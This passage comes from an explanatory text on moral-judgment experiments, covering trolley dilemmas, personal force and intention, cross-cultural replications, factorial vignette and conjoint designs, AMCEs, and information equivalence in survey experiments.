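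With contact, by contrast, people could usually state the principle but did not always endorse it. In 13% of contact justifications, they denied that touching the victim made a moral difference, although they had just rated the two stories differently. One participant admitted to having been fooled because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that "that view is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues think people probably judged these cases by intuition, worked out the principle when asked for a reason, and then decided it was a bad principle.

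A sufficient justification may instead overstate the role of conscious reasoning, because someone can work out a principle afterwards and sincerely report it as the reason. Presenting the two stories side by side makes this easier by highlighting the difference between pushing a man and pulling a lever. Cushman and colleagues therefore accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it.

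An analyst who used people's written reasons to choose between induced principles, as Bell and colleagues did with the chatbot answers, would usually have arrived at the action principle. In the intention pairs, more than two-thirds of the reasons would not have helped, and some would have suggested a feature that did not affect the ratings. A principle can describe people's verdicts well even if few people mention it and some reject it.

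### From contact to personal force

Frank touches the man and also supplies the force that moves him, whereas Evan pulls a lever and lets gravity move him. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, call this second feature personal force. It is present when the force that directly affects the victim comes from the agent's own muscles, as when he pushes someone with his hands or with a stick. Pulling a trigger takes muscle too, but the explosion propels the bullet, so firing a gun does not count. Personal force, rather than contact, could therefore explain the result from the original contact pairs. Cushman worked on both papers, so he was helping to reinterpret his own result.

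Each participant read one of four versions of the footbridge case, written to separate the features. In each, Joe can stop a trolley and save five workmen if a sixth workman, who wears a heavy backpack, falls onto the track.

- He pushes the workman with his hands (contact, personal force and closeness).
- He pushes him with a pole (personal force and closeness).
- Standing next to him, he opens a trapdoor with a switch (closeness only).
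- He opens the trapdoor from a distance (none of the three).

Each version differs from the next in one of the named features. Participants recruited in public places in New York and Boston rated how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Neither replacing the hands with a pole nor moving Joe away from the footbridge changed the ratings significantly. Replacing the pole with a switch raised them significantly, by 0.40 standard deviations.

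A second experiment makes the reassignment easier to follow because its published averages can be subtracted from one another. Greene and colleagues gave each of 91 people one of three versions of a story in which five swimmers are drowning and a speedboat can reach them only if it sheds the weight of a passenger who cannot swim. Participants used the same seven-point scale that Cushman and colleagues had used. The average rating was 2.28 when the driver pushed the passenger out with his hands, 2.33 when he pushed him with an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger tumbled off the back.

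The first and last versions, hands and acceleration, differ by about one point, and an experimenter with only those two could have called the difference an effect of contact. Cushman and colleagues had found a difference of 0.89 points in their own speedboat contact pair. The oar version separates contact from personal force. Going from hands to oar removes the contact and adds 0.05 points, while going from oar to acceleration removes the personal force and adds 0.97, so nearly all of the difference is associated with personal force.

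The contact principle was a fair description of the original ratings because agents who touched their victims in those stories usually also pushed them. It fails in stories that separate touching from pushing. The speedboat experiment had only about 30 people per version, so it can't rule out a modest effect of contact, but the footbridge experiment had larger groups and gave a similar result.

Personal force may not be the full explanation either. Pushing someone with a pole differs from opening a trapdoor in ways the definition does not mention. For instance, the victim could resist a pole, or the agent could change his mind halfway through. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may depend on such live interaction between agent and victim, and they leave open whether pulling or throwing would count as personal force. Researchers could test each of these suggestions with a more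 closely matched pair.

### When force and intention occur together

In all four footbridge cases the workman's body stops the trolley, so his death is part of the plan. Greene and colleagues next asked whether personal force would matter if the harm were only a side effect. In two new stories, a man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and a switch that can save the five. In one, Joe runs for the switch and knocks the man off on the way. In the other, Joe has to push the man aside to reach it. Two further stories involve no personal force. Joe diverts the trolley onto a loop of track that leads back to the five, where either a man's body or a heavy weight behind him stops it.

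Of the four acts, only the deliberate push received clearly lower acceptability ratings. Accidentally knocking the man off while hurrying was rated about as acceptable as diverting the trolley, even though it involved both contact and personal force. The man's role on the loop made no significant difference. Personal force therefore interacted with intention, lowering acceptability only when the agent also intended the harm.

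This result depends on counting the push as intended harm. Joe doesn't use the man to stop anything and would be happy for him to survive the fall. Greene and colleagues count the harm as intended because the plan requires a separate harmful movement, but they concede that, strictly speaking, the plan requires only the push. The two footbridge stories make a close pair, as do the two loop stories, but the footbridge stories also have a different setting from the loop stories, so they differ in much more than personal force.

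The original data from 2006 offered another way to check. Greene and colleagues took the 19 stories in which the agent acts and recoded them for personal force. These are the average ratings on the seven-point scale:

| | No personal force | Personal force | Effect of personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 | +0.28 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 | −0.66 |
| Effect of harming as a means | −0.67 | −1.61 | Interaction: −0.94 |

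Personal force lowered permissibility ratings when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, ratings were slightly higher with personal force, but not significantly. Harming as a means lowered ratings by 0.67 points even without personal force, unlike in the loop stories, and by more than twice as much with it. Each figure in the table averages three to six different stories, so these comparisons are less tightly controlled than those within a minimal pair. Still, a principle based only on means, or only on personal force, would again miss part of the pattern.

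### The same cases in 45 countries

Most participants in these experiments lived in the United States or other English-speaking countries. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the work of Greene and colleagues with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They publicly registered their hypotheses and main analyses beforehand. They sorted the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, using groupings from earlier research on moral preferences. Each participant judged one trolley case and then a speedboat case of the same type.

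The main analysis left out 80.6% of these people. By far the most common reason was that they said they already knew about dilemmas in which causing one death saves several people (52.7%). Others failed questions about what they had read, found the material confusing, had technical problems or were not native speakers of the survey's language. Bago and colleagues worried that excluding so many people might distort the sample, for example by removing more of the educated participants. They therefore repeated the analysis with participants who knew such dilemmas included, and again with nobody excluded.

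They used Bayes factors to measure the strength of the evidence. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect of the expected kind as if there is none. They counted a factor of at least 10 as strong evidence for an effect, a factor of at most 1/10 as strong evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. With all the exclusions applied, the results on the nine-point scale were as follows.

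| Cluster | Effect of personal force, trolley | Effect of personal force, speedboat | Interaction with intention, trolley | Bayes factor for that interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | −0.85 | −1.18 | +0.11 | 0.6 |
| Southern | −1.10 | −0.72 | −1.00 | 9.4 |
| Western | −0.59 | −0.51 | −1.23 | about 150 billion |

The effect of personal force passed the threshold in every cluster, in both stories and under every set of exclusions. Bago and colleagues also compared pushing by hand with pushing by pole and, like Greene and colleagues, found no evidence that contact mattered.

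The interaction was strong in the Western cluster in both stories. In the Southern cluster, the trolley result fell just short of the threshold but became very strong once familiar participants were included. In the Eastern cluster, the trolley result met the threshold only when nobody was excluded. The speedboat results were inconclusive in the Southern and Eastern clusters regardless of exclusions. The paper's closing summary says that the interaction replicated in the Southern and Western clusters, which is more definite than the main analysis supports for the Southern cluster.

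None of this shows that the interaction is missing outside the West. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they would need 1,800 people per cluster to test it, but after exclusions they had 2,971 in the Western cluster, 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. Eastern participants also reported confusion about twice as often as Western ones (19.4% against 9.4%), perhaps because the stories were written for Americans. The speedboat story always came second, so the order might partly explain its weaker interaction.

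They also report an effect of intention in all three clusters, of between 0.99 and 1.47 points in the trolley cases. However, the two trolley cases differ in more than intention. In one, the agent diverts a trolley towards people on a side track, and in the other he drops a man through a trapdoor into its path. This changes the victim's role in the plan, but also whether the agent redirects an existing danger or puts someone in its way. Greene and colleagues suspected that dropping a person onto the track might count as a further harm in itself. The comparison shows that people in all three clusters prefer the first act, but intention is one of several features that could explain the preference.

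Larger surveys suggest that the order in which people rank such cases varies less between countries than the strength of their preferences. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas: a diversion to a side track, the footbridge and the loop. They found the same qualitative pattern in every country, but its strength varied substantially. According to the summary in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people in every country ranked the three cases in the same order, but those in Eastern countries were less willing to accept a sacrifice than those in Western ones. An induced principle that predicts which of two cases people will judge more harshly may therefore apply more widely than one that predicts how many will call each case wrong.

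### A hundred studies of means and side effects

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies, with 24,058 participants in total, that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. It included unpublished work to reduce the risk of missing failed experiments. Not all of the stories involve deaths. In one kind, spilled bleach is flowing towards five rare books, and someone can save them by sacrificing another person's book, either by using it to block the bleach or by diverting the bleach, which ruins the book as a side effect.

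Studies with different designs need different measures of effect, so Feltz and May ran three analyses. When separate groups rated the two kinds of case on a scale, the average difference was 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.06). When the same people rated both, the standardised difference was 0.57 (0.44 to 0.69). When people gave yes-or-no verdicts, the odds of permitting the harm were about five times as high if it was a side effect. All three averages support the distinction, and checks found no sign of publication bias.

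Results varied widely between studies. In those where separate groups gave the ratings, individual results ranged from −0.87, where people judged harm as a means *less* harshly, to 2.52. Feltz and May estimate that between 92% and 95% of the variation in each analysis reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. An average of 0.87 is therefore a poor predictor of the result for a new pair of stories.

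Physical contact accounts for part of the spread. Feltz and May marked the studies in which the agent touched the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case. When separate groups rated the two cases, the average effect was 0.99 in those studies and 0.41 in the others. When the same people rated both cases, the averages were 0.71 and 0.24. For yes-or-no verdicts without contact, the odds ratio was 2.18, which implies that if half of the judges permit a harm as a means, about 69% permit it as a side effect.

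Feltz and May describe contact as a moderator, but in the studies they marked, the edit changed both contact and means. The difference would be larger in those studies even if contact only added its own separate effect, without amplifying the effect of means. In the invented trolley example, changing contact as well as means made the drop in permission 45 points larger, but only 20 of those points came from the interaction. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs cases that involve contact but not harm as a means, like the ones in which Joe knocks a man off a footbridge while running.

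Feltz and May consider several explanations for the pattern they found. One is that people respond chiefly to typical acts of violence, which tend to combine harm as a means with bodily contact. Another is that people care about whether the victim is being used, and contact only helps them notice it. Feltz and May compare contact to having one's eyes open, which affects whether one judges an object to be red but is not a reason for thinking so. The two explanations make similar predictions about trolley cases but would support different principles.

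The remaining effect does not always appear in the loop case, which involves no contact. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used a web survey to study the doctrine of double effect, the traditional name for a family of principles based on the distinction between means and side effects. In that survey, 56% of people judged it permissible to divert the trolley when the man's body stopped it, and 72% when a heavy object behind him did. Feltz and May compare this result with three other studies of the same pair. John Mikhail found 48% and 62%, Aaron Zimmerman found 89% for both versions, and May found 77% for both.

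Greene and colleagues, who also found no difference, think the wording explains the earlier results. In the version where the man's body stops the trolley, participants read that there was a heavy object on the side track and that "The heavy object is 1 man". In the other version, the man stood in front of the heavy object. Describing a person as an object may well make killing him seem worse. If they are right, the wording partly or wholly caused a difference of 14 or 16 points that looked like support for a centuries-old moral doctrine. Feltz and May suggest that the effect without contact is real but small, and that many experiments failed to find it because they had too few participants.

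### The people behind an average

Greene et al. and Bago et al. gave each participant only one version of a story, so their averages don't show how many individuals would change their verdict from one version to another. Feltz and May suggest that perhaps half of people draw a strong distinction between means and side effects, with a standardised difference of 1, and the other half draw none. That would give an average of about 0.5, roughly what many of these studies find.

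Cushman and colleagues did have ratings of both versions from the same people, and their published figures show that not everyone moved in the same direction. In the intention pair called Switch, the average difference was 0.28 points with a standard deviation of 1.77. On a seven-point scale, one person's two ratings can differ by at most 6 points. If nobody had gone against the principle, the widest possible spread would come from about 5% of people moving the full 6 points while the rest didn't move at all. The standard deviation would then be

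√(0.28 × (6 − 0.28)) ≈ 1.27.

The actual figure is well above this, so some people must have rated harm as a means *more* permissible than harm as a side effect.

Those people may hold the opposite principle, or they may have misread a story, clicked the wrong button or used the scale a little differently the second time. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody rated the same story twice, so there is no noise floor for any of the 332 participants. The same uncertainty applies to someone whose ratings fitted the principle in a single pair. To learn whether the intention principle describes how one person judges, an experimenter would have to give that person several intention pairs, mixed with repeated stories, and see whether the ratings change more consistently between the two versions of a pair than between repeats.

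## Factorial vignettes: varying many features at once

Cushman and colleagues' contact pairs changed touching and pushing together, and a later experiment separated them by adding another version of the story. Researchers can plan to separate such features from the start by using a *factorial vignette*, a short case assembled from several features whose values they vary independently. Each judge reads one or more versions, and the researcher estimates the effect of every feature from the same set of verdicts.

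Sociologists began using the method in the 1970s and called it the factorial survey. Market researchers developed a closely related method, conjoint analysis, to find out which features of a product people value. Judges in a factorial survey usually rate one case at a time, while in conjoint analysis they often rank several options or choose among them.

Political scientists took up conjoint analysis later, partly because of a weakness in ordinary survey experiments. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes this weakness using two experiments on attitudes to immigration. One used a news article about either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant, and changed his face, name and country of origin together. Any of these could have caused a difference in attitudes, as could whatever readers assumed about his education, language or religion. The other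 changed a single word, asking whether the United States should admit more "low" or "high" skilled immigrants. Its result is easier to interpret, but the design tests only one feature at a time, and people may respond differently when their attention is on one feature than when they have a fuller description.

### Building the cases

Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, asked 408 students at German universities whether the earnings of invented employees were fair. They described each employee by eight features: age, sex, qualifications, occupation, experience, time with the firm, number of children and earnings. Each feature had two to ten values, which gives 48,000 possible employees.

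The researchers excluded illogical and very implausible combinations, such as a medical doctor without a university degree. From the rest they selected 240 vignettes using D-efficiency, a statistical criterion that favours sets in which the features are as nearly uncorrelated as possible and each value appears about equally often. They then divided these into 12 decks of 20, and each student rated one deck.

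Excluding impossible cases brings back some of the original problem. If every doctor in the vignettes has a degree, the verdicts can't show how people would judge the pay of a doctor without one. Hainmueller and colleagues faced this in an experiment on admitting immigrants, in which every research scientist and doctor had at least two years of college. An effect estimated under such a restriction applies only where the other features allow both values of the feature being tested, unless the researcher assumes that the effect is the same everywhere. Moral cases have similar restrictions. An agent who strangles someone always touches him, so vignettes can't vary strangling and contact independently.

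### Choosing which versions to use

Few experiments can show every judge every version, and a poor selection of versions can make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose a researcher adds a third feature to the invented trolley rescues, whether the agent works for the railway, and it makes no difference to anyone's verdict. She now has eight versions, which she divides into two decks of four.

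| Deck | Used as a means | Contact | Works for the railway | Judges who permit the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 75% |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | 60% |
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 85% |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| 2 | No | No | No | 85% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 30% |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 75% |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 60% |

In deck 1, an average of 57.5% of participants permit the act when the agent works for the railway and 67.5% when he doesn't, so the job appears to lower permission by 10 points. In deck 2, it appears to raise permission by the same amount. Neither effect is real. In deck 1, the agent works for the railway only in the versions where means and contact are both present or both absent, so the interaction between means and contact looks like an effect of the job. Combining the decks cancels the two errors.

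Statisticians say that deck 1 *confounds* the effect of the job with the interaction. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* (Atzmüller and Steiner, 2010) compares random and planned selection of versions. Random selection confounds effects haphazardly, and the analysis then relies heavily on the assumption that there are no interactions. With planned selection, the researcher chooses which effects to confound. If she gives the two decks above to different groups of judges, she can still estimate the effect of each feature and the interaction of each pair. Only the interaction of all three features is confounded with any difference between the groups. If she instead drew four of the eight versions at random, she might get four in which means and contact always occur together, which was the original problem.

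Hainmueller and colleagues also choose features at random, but they draw them afresh for each case instead of fixing a small set of cases beforehand. Accidental correlations between features then tend to even out as verdicts accumulate, and researchers don't have to assume that features don't interact. In one experiment, they asked 311 people to rate invented presidential candidates with eight features. There were 186,624 possible candidates and only 3,466 ratings, so at least 98% of the candidates never appeared. Even so, each of the six religions appeared in about 580 ratings, which is enough to compare them. Planned decks work better when there are few verdicts or when the researcher needs to protect a particular interaction from confounding.

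### What the average effect measures

The usual result of such an experiment is a list of *average marginal component effects* (AMCEs), a quantity that Hainmueller and colleagues defined. For a feature that is either present or absent, and judges who rate one case at a time, it is

AMCE = Σ *p*(*b*) × E[*Y*(1, *b*) − *Y*(0, *b*)], summed over all *b*.

Here *b* is one combination of the other features, called a background, and *p*(*b*) is how often that background occurs. *Y*(1, *b*) and *Y*(0, *b*) are the verdicts the same judge would give with the feature present and absent, and E is the average over judges. The researcher finds the mean effect of adding the feature to each background, then averages these effects, weighting each background by how often it occurs. When judges choose between two options, *b* also includes the features of the competing option.

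We can't observe how a judge who read only one version would have judged the other. But because versions are assigned at random, the judges who see a feature are comparable to those who don't. If the researcher assigned each feature independently of the others, she can estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) by subtracting the average rating without the feature from the average rating with it. Twenty ratings from one person contain less information than one rating each from 20 people, and her analysis should allow for this. If judges rate several cases, she also has to assume that earlier cases don't affect later verdicts, which Norcross's students showed is not always true. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing each person's first response with the later ones.

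As the trolley example showed, an AMCE depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges. If contact occurs in a share *q* of those rescues,

AMCE of means = −10 − 20*q*.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is −12 points if contact occurs in 10% of cases and −28 if it occurs in 90%, so two research teams could test identical judges and correctly report different effects. If a feature made judges harsher in half the backgrounds and more lenient by the same amount in the other half, its AMCE would be zero.

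Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence allows researchers to exaggerate an effect, deliberately or not, by giving more weight to the cases where it is strongest. They recommend stating the weights and weighting every possible combination equally unless there is a good reason not to. They also see an advantage, because researchers can recalculate the average for a different mix if the experiment included the relevant combinations. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) argue that researchers should choose the mix more carefully instead of weighting everything equally, and some political scientists now generate profiles in more realistic proportions.

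The right weights depend on why a researcher is testing the induced principle. To predict how often judges will permit the acts in some collection of cases, she would use the proportions in that collection. To find out whether using someone as a means has any effect without contact, she has to report its effects with and without contact separately, because neither can be recovered from their average.

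Awad and colleagues (2018) also used AMCEs to summarise responses to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. These averages also depend on the mix of cases. Visitors knew exactly who would die under each option, which drivers hardly ever do, so the averages describe preferences when deaths are certain. People might weigh the same victims differently if each option carried only a risk of killing them.

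Researchers can estimate an interaction between two features by comparing the AMCE of one at two values of the other. When features have many values, the usual measure of interaction depends on which values researchers choose as the baseline. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* proposes an alternative, the average marginal interaction effect, whose relative size does not depend on the baseline.

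### When the average and the majority disagree

A feature can have a positive AMCE when most people prefer the alternative. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this can happen even if every participant has consistent preferences.

In an invented example, judges compare two lies and choose the more excusable one. Each lie protects either a friend or a stranger, and either costs someone money or costs nothing. Forty percent of the judges care first about friendship. They excuse the lie for a friend, and consider the cost only if both lies protect a friend or both protect a stranger. The other 60% care first about the cost. They excuse the lie that costs nothing, and if the costs are equal, they excuse the lie for a stranger. All four kinds of lie are equally common, and judges toss a coin when both lies are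 of the same kind.

| Judges | Share of judges | Lie for a friend chosen | Lie for a stranger chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship first | 40% | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| Cost first | 60% | 37.5% | 62.5% | −25 points |
| All judges | 100% | 52.5% | 47.5% | +5 points |

The AMCE of protecting a friend is +5 points, even though 60% of judges find a lie for a friend *less* excusable when the costs are equal. The average is positive because the minority base many of their choices on friendship, while the majority use it only to break ties.

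Defenders of the AMCE reply that this is true of averages in general. A drug can lengthen life on average even if it slightly shortens the lives of most patients. They also argue that strength of preference is worth measuring when options differ in several ways. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if the candidates were otherwise identical, but real candidates always differ in other ways, and handedness has practically no effect on elections. The AMCE of handedness would be close to zero, which is more informative than the size of the majority that prefers right-handed candidates. In an election that resembles the experiment, a feature's AMCE is its average effect on a candidate's expected vote share, whatever the structure of voters' preferences.

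This is a good defence of using the AMCE to predict shares of choices, but it doesn't support a claim such as "most judges think lies for friends are more excusable", which a language model might well write after reading the choices in the example. To test that claim, a researcher needs to know how individuals judge, and a typical conjoint experiment collects too few choices from each person to estimate the share who prefer a feature. With some changes to the task, researchers can estimate effects for each respondent, as *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* does for preferences about admitting immigrants. These estimates can show whether people largely agree or whether opposing groups are being averaged together.

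### Character, deed and consequences

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) used factorial vignettes in *Deciphering moral intuition* to test their agent-deed-consequence model of moral judgment. According to the model, people quickly evaluate a person's character, the act and its outcome, and combine the three into a verdict. Ordinary trolley cases don't test the model well because they rarely vary the agent's character.

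In the first story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The story varies three features. The man has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her. He either tells her what the doctor suspects or lies about it. Two weeks later, either the suspicion proves false, or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. In the first experiment, 525 people recruited online read all eight versions in random order and rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

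A second experiment gave 786 other people just one version each. They also read one version of a more dramatic story, in which an armed jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants to protect either innocent people or the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow, and then the pilot and the four passengers either survive or die. These are the average effects of changing each feature from bad to good:

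| Feature | Syphilis, all eight versions per person | Syphilis, one version per person | Plane, one version per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character or motive | +1.86 | +2.05 | +0.50 |
| Deed | +4.44 | +4.17 | +1.46 |
| Consequences | +0.55 | +1.21 | +2.93 |

All nine effects are statistically significant. In the plane vignette, the outcome had twice the effect of the deed, but an analyst who saw only the syphilis verdicts might induce the principle that honesty matters far more than results.

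In the second experiment, each person read a single version of the syphilis story. The three effects came in the same order as in the first experiment, and Dubljević and colleagues conclude that this rules out contrast between the versions as an explanation of the first results. But the effect of the consequences was more than twice as large in the second experiment, so comparing eight versions in the first may well have changed how much weight people gave to the outcome.

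The features also interacted. Adding up the published coefficients for the group that read one version each gives the effect of the husband's loyalty in every background:

| | His wife has symptoms | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| He lies to her | +0.06 | +1.48 |
| He tells her the truth | +3.45 | +2.78 |

Loyalty has an average effect of about two points over the four backgrounds, but a single minimal pair could have shown almost no effect or one of about three and a half points, depending on the background.

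These estimates come from about 100 people per version, and the smallest is not very stable. When everyone read all eight versions, loyalty added about one point even when the man lied and his wife fell ill. In both experiments, loyalty mattered more when he told the truth. Readers may treat honesty as confirmation of a good character. During the pretests, some participants said that a loyal husband who lies might only have been loyal because he had no chance to cheat. If readers reason this way, changing the deed also changed what they believed about the agent, so the design did not fully separate the two.

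The interactions were different in the plane vignette. Calming the thief instead of crippling him raised the average rating by about one point less when everyone survived than when everyone died. This may reflect how people weigh acts against outcomes, but it could also come from the scale's upper limit. With a good motive, deed and outcome, the average rating was about 9.2 out of 10, which left little room to rise further.

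Dubljević and colleagues describe the syphilis story as low-stakes and the plane story as high-stakes. The stories also differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that these differences, rather than the stakes, may have changed the interactions. Testing the role of the stakes would require varying them within one story, for example by making the disease either fatal or trivial.

The judges also differed from one another. The researchers asked what people consider important in a moral situation, including whether someone ends up better or worse off. In the plane scenario, the outcome changed ratings by about one point more among people who scored one standard deviation higher on this concern for consequences. Age, sex, education and social status had no detectable effect on the ratings. A principle that describes the average judge in this experiment would therefore fit some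 people better than others, and demographic data would not help identify them.

### When the order of the features changes the answer

The more features a vignette has, the harder it is for a judge to keep them all in mind. In *First equals most important?*, Auspurg and Jäckle (2012) tested whether the order of the features affects the results. Students at three German universities each rated the earnings of 20 invented employees on an 11-point scale from "far too low" to "far too high". Each description listed either 8 or 12 features in a table, in one of two orders. Half of the students also had to suggest a fair amount whenever they rated the earnings as unfair.

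With 8 features and one question, the order made no significant difference. With 12 features, it significantly changed the effects of age, experience and time with the firm. Students tended to regard long-serving employees as overpaid compared with recent recruits in one order, but as underpaid in the other. Experience fell from the fifth most important feature to the eleventh. A researcher who had used only one of these orders would have had no sign of the problem.

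Adding the second question produced an order effect even with 8 features, though it was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). In the 12-feature version, the effect was clear among students who found the task difficult and not significant among those who found it easy. Overload seems to matter more than position, since Auspurg and Jäckle found no general advantage for the features listed first. The three features that changed significantly were in the middle of the table in both orders.

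They also calculated how much more a man could earn than an equally qualified woman before students judged the two salaries differently. The gap was 341 euros a month in one order and 35 euros in the other. Much of this large difference could be chance, because a direct test found no significant difference between the orders in the effect of gender (*p* = 0.32). The reversal for long-serving employees is better evidence of a problem.

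One remedy is to vary the order of features between judges, so that no feature always has the same position. Hainmueller and colleagues did this for their presidential candidates, keeping each judge's order the same throughout. Varying the order works best with tables, and in a separate experiment Sauer and colleagues found no difference between ratings of tables and ratings of prose. But their vignettes described employees, who are easy to present as a list of attributes. A story about a lie and its consequences is harder to reorder, because the lie has to come first.

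### Factorial designs compared with separate pairs

Suppose 800 judges each read one vignette, and a researcher wants to test four features. If she writes a separate minimal pair for each feature, 100 judges see each version. If she combines the features in a factorial design, every verdict counts towards all four effects, and she can compare 400 judges who saw a given feature with 400 who didn't. The random error in each average effect is then about half as large, provided that changing the other features doesn't make the verdicts vary much more.

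Interactions take more judges to measure than average effects. To find out whether one feature changes the effect of another, a researcher has to compare four groups of 200, and the error is twice that of an average effect. Measuring interactions as precisely as average effects would take about 3,200 judges instead of 800. The number of versions also grows quickly, from 16 with four two-valued features to 1,024 with ten. Most experiments with many features can therefore estimate average effects and a few chosen interactions, but not a feature's effect in each combination of the others.

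A factorial design suits a researcher who already has several plausible rivals to an induced principle and can combine them freely. Means and contact meet that condition. The design also makes the study's purpose less obvious than showing two nearly identical stories side by side, and Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that judges may answer more candidly when a case gives them several ways to justify their choice. If the features almost never occur separately, or if a vignette sounds strange when they do, a few carefully written pairs are probably better.

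The same text also has to make sense with every combination of values, which tends to make the stories plainer and more artificial. Dubljević and colleagues started with seven stories. They dropped one because experts found it implausible, two because readers kept asking for clarification, and two more because the changes did not affect ratings of the agent, deed or consequences as intended, which left only the syphilis and plane stories.

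Some evidence suggests that artificial descriptions can still predict real decisions. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared survey answers about invented applicants for citizenship with real votes on naturalisation in Switzerland, and the applicants' characteristics had similar effects in both. However, the real voters also worked from short written descriptions of strangers, so the survey resembled the decision unusually closely. Someone who learns that a friend has lied to his wife, by contrast, doesn't receive the facts as a list of attributes.

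A factorial design can separate the effects of only the features that the researcher varies. If the agent pushed the victim in every contact version, the estimated effect of contact would include the effect of personal force, no matter how many people judged the vignettes.

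## Studies of whether an edit changes only the feature it names

An experimenter controls every word of a vignette but not what readers infer from them. If an agent pushes past a bystander, some readers will imagine that the agent is angry, although the story never mentions his mood. A minimal pair can therefore differ in more than its target feature even when the two texts differ by a single word.

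Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that a pair has to meet. Two versions have *information equivalence* if the edit changes what readers believe about the feature it names and no other belief that could affect their answers. Let *B*ᵢ(1) stand for the background beliefs that reader *i* would hold after reading the version with the feature, and *B*ᵢ(0) for those the same reader would hold after reading the version without it. The condition is

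*B*ᵢ(1) = *B*ᵢ(0) for every reader *i*.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that an edit changes only the feature it names, since comparable readers may still infer different things from the versions. If they do, the difference in verdicts is a real effect of the wording, but it need not have the same size or even direction as the effect of the target feature. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

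They also predict which beliefs will change. Readers know roughly which things go together in the world, and they use this knowledge to fill in what a story leaves out. If they learn that a country is a democracy, they will think it more likely to be in Europe. When an experimenter edits a vignette to test an induced principle, the edit is therefore most likely to change readers' beliefs about things that usually accompany the target feature, and those are often the rival features that the experimenter wanted to exclude.

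### Describing a country as a democracy

The main experiment extended an earlier one by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks on whether people are less willing to attack democracies. In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. All of them said whether they would support using force against it and answered questions about ten background matters, such as its region, main religion, wealth, oil reserves and alliances. The background questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to treat the answers as results of its form of government.

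With the shortest version of the story, all ten beliefs differed significantly between the two groups. Readers of the democratic version were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an American ally, and that it lacked large oil reserves.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, some participants read a sentence saying that the situation was general and did not concern a specific country in the news. Their beliefs differed about as much as the other participants' did.

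A longer version of the story described the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This brought the two groups' beliefs about trade and alliances closer together. It did the same for joint military exercises and investment, which the story didn't mention but which tend to go with trade and alliances. Some difference almost always remained, and beliefs about region, religion, race, wealth and oil still differed widely.

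The third remedy was to give the country's form of government an accidental cause. An officer shoots at the elected president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the democracy continues, and in the other he dies and the army takes over. Dafoe and colleagues call this an *embedded natural experiment*. Whether the shot kills the president has nothing to do with the country's religion or oil, so readers have little reason to infer either from its form of government. This remedy worked best by far. It brought the groups closer even on trade and alliances, which the longer story had described explicitly.

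In all three stories, people were less willing to attack a democracy. The estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination version. The leaks were widespread, but they don't seem to have produced the effect.

An embedded accident can introduce new differences. For example, readers may sympathise with a president who has survived a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues checked this with a version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and the result was similar. The story also limits the conclusion to countries where a single assassination could end democracy, which excludes countries such as Belgium. Adding many details can make the country unbelievable, and even one detail can make a leak worse. Setting the story in the Middle East would fix readers' beliefs about region, but it would make the word "democracy" a stronger clue to religion, since the two are more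 closely related there than in the world as a whole.

Other experiments had mixed results. In one, about a dispute between China and the United States, readers thought China's military more hostile if it had shot down an American plane than if it had not. The difference disappeared when the story instead had two planes either collide or narrowly miss each other, which separates the harm from the intention behind it. Another experiment tested whether subsidised childcare makes people more willing to accept a demanding promotion. Its story awarded childcare places by lottery, which reduced but didn't remove the differences in what readers believed about the firm. The story never gave the odds, so readers told of a win may have concluded that the firm had plenty of places, and readers told of a loss that the lottery was a publicity stunt.

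### From a stranger to your child

Suppose a language model reads a set of verdicts about lies and proposes the principle "People may lie to protect their own children". To test it, an experimenter writes two versions of a story in which you exaggerate a patient's symptoms to a hospital clerk so that the patient sees a doctor sooner. The patient is a stranger in one version and your child in the other.

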